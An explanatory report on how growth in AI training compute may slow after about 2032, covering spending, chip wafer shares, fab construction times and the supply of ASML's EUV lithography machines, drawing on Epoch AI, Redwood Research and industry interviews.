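# AI progress after 2032 if it depends on new chip factories, more chips and better chips

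## What drives AI progress, and why its inputs may grow more slowly in the 2030s

Compute is the amount of computation used to train, test or run AI systems. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. Along with better algorithms and more data, compute has driven most of the progress in AI since about 2010. The compute used for the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year over that period, according to *AI in 2030*, a study of current trends that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group Epoch AI.

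Most of that growth came from sources that have a limit. Developers spent more money each year, took a larger share of the chips that existing factories could make, and ran their machines for longer. But investors will lend only so much, and AI's share of the chips cannot exceed 100%. Once developers have used up these sources, compute can grow only as fast as the chip industry builds factories, produces more chips and improves each chip. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote in a 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast that growth of over 4x a year cannot continue beyond this decade, whether one looks at chips, electric power or the fraction of GDP that training would consume.

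### What the compute is for

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training sets them. The model predicts, for example, the next word of a text, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over trillions of words. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the program strengthens whatever led to good answers. Training compute is the total FLOP used in all of a model's training. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

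Companies also need compute for experiments, in which researchers test ideas in many smaller runs before committing to a large one, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Little is known about how they divide their chips among these uses. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in early 2025 that OpenAI used roughly half its compute for experiments, a quarter for large training runs and a quarter for customers. Epoch AI estimated from reported spending and energy use that inference takes 60 to 80% of compute at large developers. The estimates may differ because they describe different companies.

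Compute for one use can partly substitute for compute for another. A better-trained model needs less computation per answer, so in Epoch AI's example, a company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could get output of the same quality by using 10 on each. A chip shortage therefore affects both training and the search for better algorithms, which depends on experiments. Ryan Greenblatt explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that plentiful compute lets researchers "paper over" an imperfect implementation or badly chosen settings, and so notice a good idea that a smaller test would have missed.

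### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute accounts for both hardware and algorithms by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a chosen starting year.

Suppose a company trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP last year. This year it uses 3.5 times as much compute, and its researchers have found methods that do with one operation what used to take 4.5. Training an equally good model with last year's methods would take about 16 times the original compute (3.5 × 4.5), so the company's effective compute has grown about 16x.

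Those two factors are Greenblatt's estimates of the real yearly rates, from Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). The algorithmic estimate is much less certain. Greenblatt started from an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed to predict text at a given accuracy fell about threefold a year. He then used his own judgment to raise the figure, because he thought practical skills such as programming had improved faster than text prediction. He also warns that a single number loses some detail, since some methods help only in very large runs and some have helped competition mathematics far more than other work.

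### How a chip comes to exist

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design an AI chip by laying out tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. They send the layout to a manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan. The manufacturer takes months to print the pattern layer by layer onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, in a factory called a fab. Most AI chips come from leading-edge nodes, the most advanced manufacturing processes in volume production. Developing such a process costs billions of dollars, and a new fab can cost tens of billions, according to Fortune (2025).

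A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, each carrying one copy of the circuit. Dies for AI processors are so large that a wafer holds only a few dozen, and defects ruin some of them. Without fast access to data, a die would be idle most of the time, so a packaging plant mounts one or more dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and wires them together into one unit. This step is called advanced packaging, and people usually use "AI chip" to mean the whole package. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have two dies per package.

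Packages go into servers, and servers into racks. A Blackwell rack holds 72 packages and, by Nesov's figures, costs about $4 million including its share of everything around it. The data centre supplies power, cooling and the network that lets the racks work together on one model. Nesov expected the site at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, to hold 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell packages in 2026. A shortage anywhere along this chain limits the usable compute, because dies without memory or racks without electricity add none.

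### Two ways to break down training compute

Training compute can be traced back to a budget:

training compute = spending × price-performance × running time

Spending here means the cost of the training system, and price-performance means the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys (FLOP per second per dollar). Nesov describes a typical large system of 2024 as having 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and costing $4–5 billion in total. Each chip has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the whole system is rated at about 10²⁰. Chips in a training run reach perhaps 40% of their rated speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Three and a half months at that level comes to a little under 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Nesov's rough figure of 3 × 10²⁶.

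The other way starts from the factories:

training compute = chip area produced × computing speed per area × share used in one run × running time

A commenter under Nesov's post proposed this version. (Strictly, the area is that of the accumulated stock, since a run uses chips from several years of production.) The two formulas count the same operations, so they should agree, and for the mid-2020s they nearly do. Redwood Research multiplies 2.6x a year for spending by 1.35x for price-performance and gets 3.5x. The commenter multiplies 1.65x for production, 1.35x for speed per area and 1.5x for the share used in one run, and gets just over 3.3x.

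Measuring inputs in dollars makes it easy to see when the spending becomes implausible. On the trend that Nesov measured, a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. But prices include the seller's profit, so spending and chip production can change at different rates. If Nvidia halved its prices, price-performance would double without any increase in chip production. If the fabs are already full, doubling everyone's budget may only make chips more expensive. A commenter suspected that Nesov had overestimated the slowdown by holding profit margins fixed. Nesov replied that the avoidable margin is at most about 60% of the cost of a system. Removing all of it would be a one-time gain that saves 2.8 years in a 22.5-year projection.

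The supply version contains no prices, so margins cannot distort it, and it focuses on how fast the number of fabs can grow. But it leaves out who would pay for them. Its third term, a company's share of the world's chips, is also hard to forecast because companies set budgets and have little reason to target a particular share. Projecting compute into the 2030s requires both versions, because either a lack of financing for fabs or a shortage of chips to buy can limit growth.

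### Sources with a ceiling and sources without

One-time sources of growth have limits, most clearly when the growth comes from a rising share, which cannot pass 100%. Redwood Research estimated in May 2025 that chips for machine learning took about 15% of fab capacity. That share could double fewer than three times, even if no capacity went to chips for phones and laptops. A single leading training run used about 2.5% of the installed AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, so that share could rise at most fortyfold. The largest buyers' share of new compute is also moving towards its limit. Dylan Patel, who analyses the chip industry, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about 30% of the compute added that year and might take 40% to 50% of the next year's.

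Competition limits how long a training run can usefully last. A developer could let a run go on for years, but a rival that started later with newer chips and better algorithms would overtake it. Epoch AI cites reports that runs at the largest developers have settled at around two months.

A repeatable source can add compute year after year. One fab can open in 2034 and another in 2035, and a faster chip can be followed by one that is faster still. The best-known example is Moore's law, which Asterisk describes as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors a chip could hold for the same price doubled about every two years. The distinction between repeatable and one-off growth is not sharp, though. Nesov points out in the same exchange that Moore's law is probably built from many one-off improvements, with engineers finding the next as each one ran out. Calling better chips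 a repeatable source therefore assumes that engineers will keep finding such improvements. Spending is only partly repeatable, because it cannot keep taking a larger share of the economy but can grow along with the economy and AI revenue.

### How to compare growth speeds

A growth factor is the number a quantity is multiplied by each year, so 1.4x means 40% growth. Doubling every two years is a factor of about 1.41x, because 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2. Total growth over several years, or from several sources, is the product of the individual factors, as in the breakdowns above.

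Percentages therefore give a poor sense of relative speed. Growth of 3.5x a year is 250% and growth of 1.5x is 50%, which makes the first look five times as fast. Comparing how long each takes to reach the same level is more useful. At 3.5x a year, compute grows tenfold in 1.8 years; at 1.5x it takes 5.7 years, about three times as long. This ratio is the same for any target, since it equals the logarithm of 3.5 divided by the logarithm of 1.5 (1.25 / 0.41, or about 3.1). Nesov uses this method when he writes that growth of 1.4x a year is "3.7x slower" than 3.55x. The 1.5x example is realistic, since the commenter under his post expected about 1.56x once the one-time sources are gone.

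A logarithmic scale also suits the effect of compute on AI, because test scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time compute is multiplied by the same number. Epoch AI found in 2025 that scores on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, had recently risen by about 14 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute. But compute accounted for a little under half of the variation in scores between models, and such a test stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. Still, if each tenfold increase raises scores by a roughly constant amount, compute growth raises them only about a third as fast when a tenfold increase takes six years instead of two.

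### The condition, and the date

This argument depends on the assumption that by about 2032 no AI will have transformed the economy or automated its own development. An AI that could do much of the world's paid work would justify spending far above any ceiling that investors now have in mind. Epoch AI cites a simplified economic model in which the best level of AI investment quickly reaches a double-digit percentage of world GDP. An AI that could do AI research might find better algorithms so fast that slow hardware growth would matter much less. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research and development around 2030 or 2031. His median guess is that four or five years' worth of progress would then happen in a single year.

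Forecasters disagree about how likely the condition is to hold. Greenblatt's forecast leaves it a substantial chance, because a median of 2031 puts half of the probability on later dates. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives it a much higher chance, and estimates only about a 30% chance that remote work will be fully automated within ten years of the paper's writing.

The year 2032 is approximate. Redwood Research expects compute growth to slow by perhaps 2029, as money or fab capacity runs short. It expects AI progress to slow two or three years later, because developers need time to make full use of the machines they already have. If investors lost patience sooner, the slowdown would come earlier, while a few more years of rising AI revenue could delay it until well into the 2030s.

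## How compute grew so fast, and which sources of that growth run out

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 4x to 6x), according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. It has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

Few technologies have grown this quickly. In 2024 Epoch AI compared an earlier estimate of compute growth, 4x a year, with other technologies in their fastest periods. Mobile phone adoption grew 2x a year, solar installations 1.5x and human genome sequencing 3.3x. If the trend of 5x a year lasted until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times the compute of early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

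The trend is least certain for the newest models, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models from after early 2025. The largest training run it knows of is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In May 2025, when Epoch AI put the trend at 4.5x a year, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought Grok 3 was the only deployed model on it. He expected growth of about 3.5x a year from then on, or possibly much less, partly because reinforcement learning is harder to scale up than earlier stages of training.

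### What the 5x consists of

Developers raised training compute by running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better chips. Greenblatt's figure of 3.5x a year (2.6x for spending times 1.35x for price-performance) leaves out the longer runs. Epoch AI found that training time across 38 large language models had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.4 gives 4.9x, almost exactly the measured trend. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 60% of the growth, and longer runs and better price-performance for about 20% each.

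The match is partly luck. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, more than this breakdown does. Epoch's *AI in 2030* also found that the purchase cost of leading training clusters had grown only 1.9x a year, against Greenblatt's 2.6x for spending. Computing speed per dollar spent on AI chips has risen by an average of 49% a year since 2023, but nearly all of that gain came after mid-2024, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

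Chip sales provide a second way to break down the growth in training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. For training compute to grow 5x a year, other sources must have supplied the remaining factor of 2. Longer runs would explain 1.4x of that, and individual runs using a larger share of the world's AI chips would explain the other 1.4x. The 2.5x itself splits into 1.49x from better price-performance and about 1.7x from higher spending. So better chips account for only about 1.5x of the 5x, and the rest came from higher spending, longer runs and the use of a larger share of the world's chips.

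### An earlier warning

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in 2022 that this growth could not last long and that a slowdown "may have already begun", because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion between processors. It expected developers to turn to better algorithms and more specialised systems.

By CSET's figures, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model of 2012, which is growth of about 5.3x a year. The slowdown CSET expected did not come, and compute has grown at almost the same rate since 2020. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much as GPT-4. Each of the three obstacles limited growth less than CSET expected. Investors paid for much larger training runs, and engineers got clusters of more than 100,000 chips to work. Manufacturers could make more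 AI chips without waiting for new fabs, because AI still used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024.

CSET was right that these inputs have limits, but it misjudged how far away they were. Any new prediction therefore has to include an estimate of how much more growth each source can provide.

### Longer runs and a larger share for each run

Training run length has the least room to grow, because runs that start later, with better algorithms and cheaper compute, overtake a run that goes on too long. Epoch AI calculates that if algorithms improve 3x a year and price-performance improves 1.35x a year, runs longer than about 8.6 months are not worthwhile (90% interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the 1.4x trend, run length would reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

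If training runs have settled at around two months, as the reports in *AI in 2030* suggest, developers could in principle still lengthen them about fourfold, but they seem to have decided against it. Greenblatt expected runs to become slightly shorter, because algorithms had begun to improve faster. In either case, longer runs add little to compute growth after the late 2020s.

The share of the world's AI chips that a single training run uses has more room to grow. *AI in 2030* put it at about 2.5% of installed capacity. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI guessed that the largest company might hold 33% of AI data-centre capacity and devote 80% of that to one run when it begins. Those guesses imply a ceiling of 26%, so the share could rise about tenfold.

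That would not last long at recent rates. In *AI in 2030*, training compute grows 4x to 5x a year and installed capacity grows 2.3x. If training runs stop getting longer, the share of capacity used by one run has to grow 1.7x to 2.2x a year to make up the whole difference. It would reach 26% in three to four years, in late 2028 or 2029.

One company could plausibly hold a third of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. OpenAI's computing power grew roughly 4x a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world total about tripled in 2025. If these rates continued, OpenAI would reach a third of the total in about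 2029. In a similar example from Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% between them and grow 4x a year while the world grows 3x would have about 80% within five years.

After that, the leading developers could increase their compute only as fast as the world's supply of AI chips grew. Epoch AI stresses that compute would still grow, because even constant investment keeps adding to the stock of chips for years.

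### AI's share of leading-edge wafers, and the year 2032

Growth in the supply of AI chips has depended on a rising share of fab capacity. Greenblatt estimated in May 2025 that this share was about 15%, which leaves room for 2.7 doublings before it reaches 100%. The commenter under Nesov's post assumes that AI chip production grows 1.65x a year. At that rate, the doublings take 3.8 years and end in early 2029, which agrees with Greenblatt's own date for the slowdown in compute. Adding his lag of two to three years before AI progress slows gives 2031 to 2032.

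The calculation makes two simplifying assumptions, which shift the date AI reaches its limit in opposite directions. It assumes that fab capacity is fixed. If leading-edge capacity grew 10% a year, AI's share of it would rise only 1.5x a year and would reach 100% around the beginning of 2030. The calculation also assumes that AI can take every wafer. If phones, laptops and other products kept a fifth of them, AI would reach its limit about five months sooner.

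The starting share matters more, and Epoch AI has since estimated it in detail. It divided TSMC's reported revenue from 3- to 5-nanometre processes (a smaller number means a newer process) by estimated wafer prices, then added an allowance for other manufacturers. This gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for the chips of 2025. From chip sales, die sizes and defect rates, Epoch AI then estimated that AI chips from the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, had used about 12% of those wafers. Including smaller designers and the networking chips in AI data centres would raise this figure somewhat, so 15% is plausible. Counting slightly older processes as usable capacity might lower the starting share to 5 or 10%.

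The share rose quickly in 2026 because nearly all the main AI chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, that year. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These percentages cover only one process and include host processors and networking chips, so they are not directly comparable with 12%.

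TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 N3 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026). That is about 2 million wafers a year, of which AI would take 1.2 million. If the world makes 3.5 to 4 million leading-edge wafers in 2026, a little more than in 2025, AI uses at least 30% of them. The true share is probably higher, because this rough estimate leaves out Blackwell chips, which TSMC makes on an older process.

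The table applies growth of 1.65x a year to each starting share and then adds Greenblatt's lag.

| AI's share of wafers at the start | Years until it reaches 100% | Share runs out | AI progress slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in mid-2025 | 6.0 | mid-2031 | 2033–2034 |
| 10% in mid-2025 | 4.6 | early 2030 | 2032–2033 |
| 12% in mid-2025 (Epoch AI) | 4.2 | late 2029 | 2031–2032 |
| 15% in mid-2025 (Redwood Research) | 3.8 | early 2029 | 2031–2032 |
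| 30% in mid-2026 (conversion above) | 2.4 | late 2028 | 2030–2031 |

Tripling the starting share from 5% to 15% moves the date by only about two years. The newest figures make it slightly earlier, and even the date in the last row may be too late. The share grew 2.5x in a year, from 12% to 30%, although part of that increase comes from counting more kinds of chip. But the 86% forecast for 2027 understates the room left for growth, because phone makers are moving their newest designs to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and AI designers can later compete for 2-nanometre wafers too.

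AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes wafers as a softer constraint in 2024 and 2025 than high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The four designers already used over 90% of the world's supply of both memory and packaging of these types in 2025, so further growth in their use depended on new production lines well before wafers ran short.

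### How much more can companies spend?

By 2026, spending was large compared with both the cash that technology companies earn and the output of the whole economy, though it has no limit as definite as 100% of wafers.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, were expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 on AI capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. Chen's *Semicon China 2026* (2026) reported figures from Mario Morales, who heads corporate strategy at AMD, of $447 billion for 2025, $650 billion for 2026 and over $720 billion for 2027. About two months later, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave over $1 trillion for 2027. The totals may cover different companies, but the gap also shows how quickly expectations rose.

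Epoch AI expected AI capex, including spending by buyers other than the hyperscalers, to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. That is almost 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP. Capex was taking more than half of the hyperscalers' operating profits, so one more doubling would push it above profits at their 2026 level. Hyperscaler capex has grown about 70% a year, doubling every 16 months, so this would happen by about 2028. After that, the companies would need higher profits or outside funding.

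Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Together that is about $72 billion. If the total grew 3.4x a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for OpenAI since its revenue reached $1 billion, it would exceed $800 billion within two years. That would pay for most of the present level of investment, including the chips that serve other companies.

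Lenders have provided money before that revenue arrived. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders.

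If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could recover money by selling the machines. Broadcom, a larger company that supplies the TPUs, would cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors were willing to lend the other $4.5 billion without that protection, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, where Google guarantees part of the rent.

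OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. (A gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes.) Internally, OpenAI forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, growth would slow from about 3x to 2.5x a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

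This is strong evidence that money will not be the limit in 2027, but weaker evidence about 2030. Borrowing brings spending forward, but developers still have to pay for it from later revenue. Broadcom and its partners in the TPU deal want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028 for several AI companies. At the price of the first deal, the machines alone could cost up to $690 billion. Guarantees on that scale would put a large risk on a few suppliers. Investors have also become more selective. Axios cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had fallen while the company spent heavily on compute.

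Revenue growth will probably slow too, although forecasts of a slowdown have a poor record so far. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's growth might already have dropped from 10x to 7x a year, and that both companies reportedly expected a slower year. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in one quarter.

More revenue also buys fewer additional chips when the fabs are full. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and TSMC planned to raise its N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to be unable to meet demand for another two years, however much customers offered to pay, because it first had to build more factory space.

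The strongest reason to expect AI capex to hit a ceiling by the early 2030s is that it would soon reach even a very high one. Suppose capex is 1% of world output at the end of 2026 and keeps growing 70% a year. It passes 2% in 2028, 5% around 2030 and 10% in 2031, and growth in the world economy delays these dates by only a few months. If investors were willing to spend 5% of world output instead of 2%, growth would therefore last less than two years longer. If capex grew faster, it would reach the ceiling even sooner. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading developers could no longer increase their share of the world's compute, continuing to grow compute 4x a year would require capex to more than double annually, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

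## Building new chip factories

Once AI chips use nearly every leading-edge wafer, making more chips of the same design requires more wafers. Chipmakers can produce them by building new fabs or installing newer equipment in old ones. Both take years and depend on machines that a single Dutch company makes.

### From an empty site to full output

A fab needs a large plot of stable ground, reliable water and electricity, trained workers, good transport and room nearby for suppliers, according to CSET's *No Permits, No Fabs*. In the United States, a company must also pass federal, state and local reviews before building one, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, but Epoch AI expects them to delay fabs much less in the current political climate.

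The core of the building is the clean room, where filters remove dust that would ruin chips. In an Intel fab, three of the four levels hold equipment that supports the clean room. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab has 1,200 production machines, called tools, and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. Building one takes 6,000 construction workers, three to five years and about $10 billion. Newer fabs can be larger. Semiconductor Digest describes plants with 2,000 tools, each of which needs about 50 connections to pipes, cables and other services.

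The building accounts for 20 to 30% of a chip factory's cost, according to Quartz (2026). For a $20 billion factory, that is $4–6 billion. Most of the rest goes to tools. Chipmakers have to order the main tools during construction because delivery takes 12 to 18 months.

Once the tools arrive, engineers install them and run test wafers through the whole sequence of steps until the results are good and repeatable. This stage, called process qualification, is slow because a wafer takes months to pass through the fab, and engineers may wait that long to see the full effect of a change. The yield, the share of dies that work, starts low and rises as engineers trace the causes of defects. On a new process, this has usually taken a year or two.

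TSMC's 2-nanometre process shows how long it takes to reach full output after production begins. Volume production started in the last quarter of 2025 with good yields. The process brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC expects annual capacity to more than double again in 2027, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). An announcement that a fab "starts production" in a given year is therefore weak evidence of how much it will produce that year.

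Construction time varies a lot between countries. Semiconductor Digest reports an industry estimate of 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, from permitting and design to the first production wafers. Builders in Taiwan completed one very large fab in about 20 months. *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, by the fab builder Exyte, gives an average of 19 months for Taiwan, but that figure only covers the time until the builder hands over the plant.

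Much of the American delay seems to come before groundbreaking. CSET examined 635 fabs from 1990 to 2020 and counted only the days between groundbreaking and production. By that measure, TrendForce reports, the United States took 736 days and Taiwan 654. The samples and periods differ, so the comparison is rough. American construction also costs about twice as much, but because tools cost about the same everywhere, Exyte estimates that a Western fab costs only about 20% more in total.

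Recent American projects have often run late. An early tally by TrendForce listed TSMC's first Arizona fab as a year behind schedule, Intel's Ohio fab as delayed from 2025 to the end of 2026, and Samsung's Texas fab as delayed to 2025. By October 2026, TSMC's second Arizona fab was slightly ahead of plan. The building was complete, workers were installing tools, and volume production was due in the third quarter of 2027. In October 2026, TSMC also announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production to start in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months after the announcement.

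Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits and the time to reach useful output. That seems reasonable for the United States. Taiwan can probably do it in about three years, if construction takes 20 months and it takes another year or more to install the tools and increase production. For a fab to supply AI companies in 2034, the chipmaker therefore needs to commit to the project between 2029 and 2031.

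### Putting new equipment into old fabs

Epoch AI estimates that re-equipping an existing fab takes about two years. The chipmaker saves the time needed for permits and construction, but still has to wait for tools, install them and raise the yield. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips.

Converting a 5-nanometre line to a newer process adds fewer wafers than it seems to, because AI companies also use the 5-nanometre wafers that the line stops making. The gain comes from better chips on each wafer, and each line can be converted to a given process only once. Chipmakers can also buy upgrades that let their existing lithography machines process more wafers per hour. This adds output sooner than building a new fab, but each machine can take only a limited number of upgrades.

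A more drastic option is to make AI chips in old fabs without upgrading them. Dwarkesh Patel raised this on his podcast in 2026 with the chip analyst Dylan Patel. TSMC has a lot of 7-nanometre capacity, and chipmakers can print 7-nanometre chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, while the newer B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Part of that threefold gain came from better design, which engineers could also use on the older process.

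Dylan Patel answered that the loss would be larger than these speeds suggest. Developers run large models on hundreds of chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one, so using less powerful chips means more time waiting for data. His main example was a gap of about 20x between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell systems running the same models. But he also said those chips come from the same process generation, so the example shows the value of better networks, and designers could apply part of that improvement to 7-nanometre chips. He accepted that AI companies might use old fabs anyway if compute became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and power.

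### The machines that only ASML makes

The finest patterns on a leading-edge chip require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. An EUV machine uses mirrors to direct light onto the wafer, printing one layer of the circuit. ASML, the only manufacturer, charges $300–400 million per machine.

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. ASML (2026) reported in July that it could make about 65 in 2026, was planning 30% more for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, as Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) works out. Customers had already booked nearly all the output through 2027, according to *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, a 2026 news article. In October ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that even the planned increases would not fully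 meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and the company began to look at a larger increase for 2028. (These figures leave out ASML's newer "High-NA" machines, which print finer patterns. TSMC does not plan to use them until 2030 or 2031.)

Dylan Patel explained how to calculate wafer output from the number of EUV machines. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. If a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, it makes about 590,000 passes a year, enough for about 30,000 finished wafers. A group of fabs producing 100,000 such wafers a month would need about 40 machines.

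Patel estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 memory wafers. Making them takes about 2 million EUV passes, or a year's work for three and a half EUV machines. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion.

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed of the machines. Tom's Hardware gives a rated speed of 230 wafers an hour for ASML's current model, three times Patel's figure, and at that speed 13 machines could do the work of 40. But the number of machines chipmakers already own suggests that real fabs run much slower than the rated speed. The world made roughly 3.5 million leading-edge wafers in 2025. Even if every wafer needed 20 passes, making them would take about 120 machines at Patel's speed and fewer than 40 at the rated speed. Chipmakers already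 owned 250 to 300 EUV machines. Memory makers use some of them, but the industry probably would not have bought so many if 40 could make all its processors.

Patel expected EUV machines to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029, partly because power stations and data centres take less time to build. He forecast about 700 machines in use by the end of 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made only AI chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

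ASML's July plan, which came after Patel's forecast, would reach the output he expected for 2030 two years early. If ASML then made 110 machines a year in 2029 and 2030, chipmakers would own about 750 by the end of 2030. That is only slightly more than he forecast, because most of those machines would have been made in earlier years. The supply of EUV machines would still allow a large expansion of AI compute before 2030, although memory makers and phone makers would need many of the machines.

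The limit becomes tighter in the 2030s. Under these assumptions, the EUV fleet grows about 22% a year from 2026 to 2030. If ASML's output then stayed at 110 machines a year, growth would fall to 15% in 2031 and 9% in 2035, because the same number of new machines would join a larger fleet each year. To keep the fleet growing 22% a year, ASML would have to make about 370 machines in 2035. Faster machines would make up part of the shortfall. ASML's next model, due in early 2027, is about 13% faster than the current one, and the company is working to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts.

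### Why ASML's suppliers expand slowly

An EUV machine has four main parts, each with its own long supply chain. The light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. The source drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser, heating the tin until it gives off EUV light. Other plants make the two stages, which carry the wafer and the pattern in opposite directions at very high acceleration and must stay aligned to about a nanometre.

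The optics are probably the hardest part to scale. Each machine needs about 18 mirrors, mainly from the German company Carl Zeiss, each with many extremely thin, nearly perfect layers. At 65 machines a year, Zeiss and other suppliers make fewer than 1,200 mirrors, too few to mass-produce. Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work and said that the company could not quickly train more. ASML then assembles each machine in the Netherlands, tests it, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months.

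Suppliers have also been slow to expand because they did not believe the demand forecasts. Patel says an AI company knows how many chips it wants, Nvidia orders somewhat fewer, and each supplier up the chain plans for fewer still. Zeiss considered growth from 60 to 100 machines a year a large expansion, but Patel thought the world needed a couple of hundred.

This second cause can change faster than the first. ASML raised its planned output soon after Patel's interview, and customers have begun asking for machines for 2029 and 2030. Suppliers will have time to build plants and train staff by 2032 if they commit to it before the end of the 2020s. The capacity of today's mirror workshops therefore does not determine how many EUV machines can be made each year in the 2030s, though nobody has yet shown that the industry can make several hundred a year.

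### The gap between 14% and 65%

SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials, projected that world capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below would grow about 14% a year, which doubles it in 5.3 years. The commenter under Nesov's post assumed that production of AI chips grows 1.65x a year, which doubles it in 1.4 years. Once AI chips use every spare wafer, chipmakers would have to expand world leading-edge capacity by 65% a year to sustain the faster rate.

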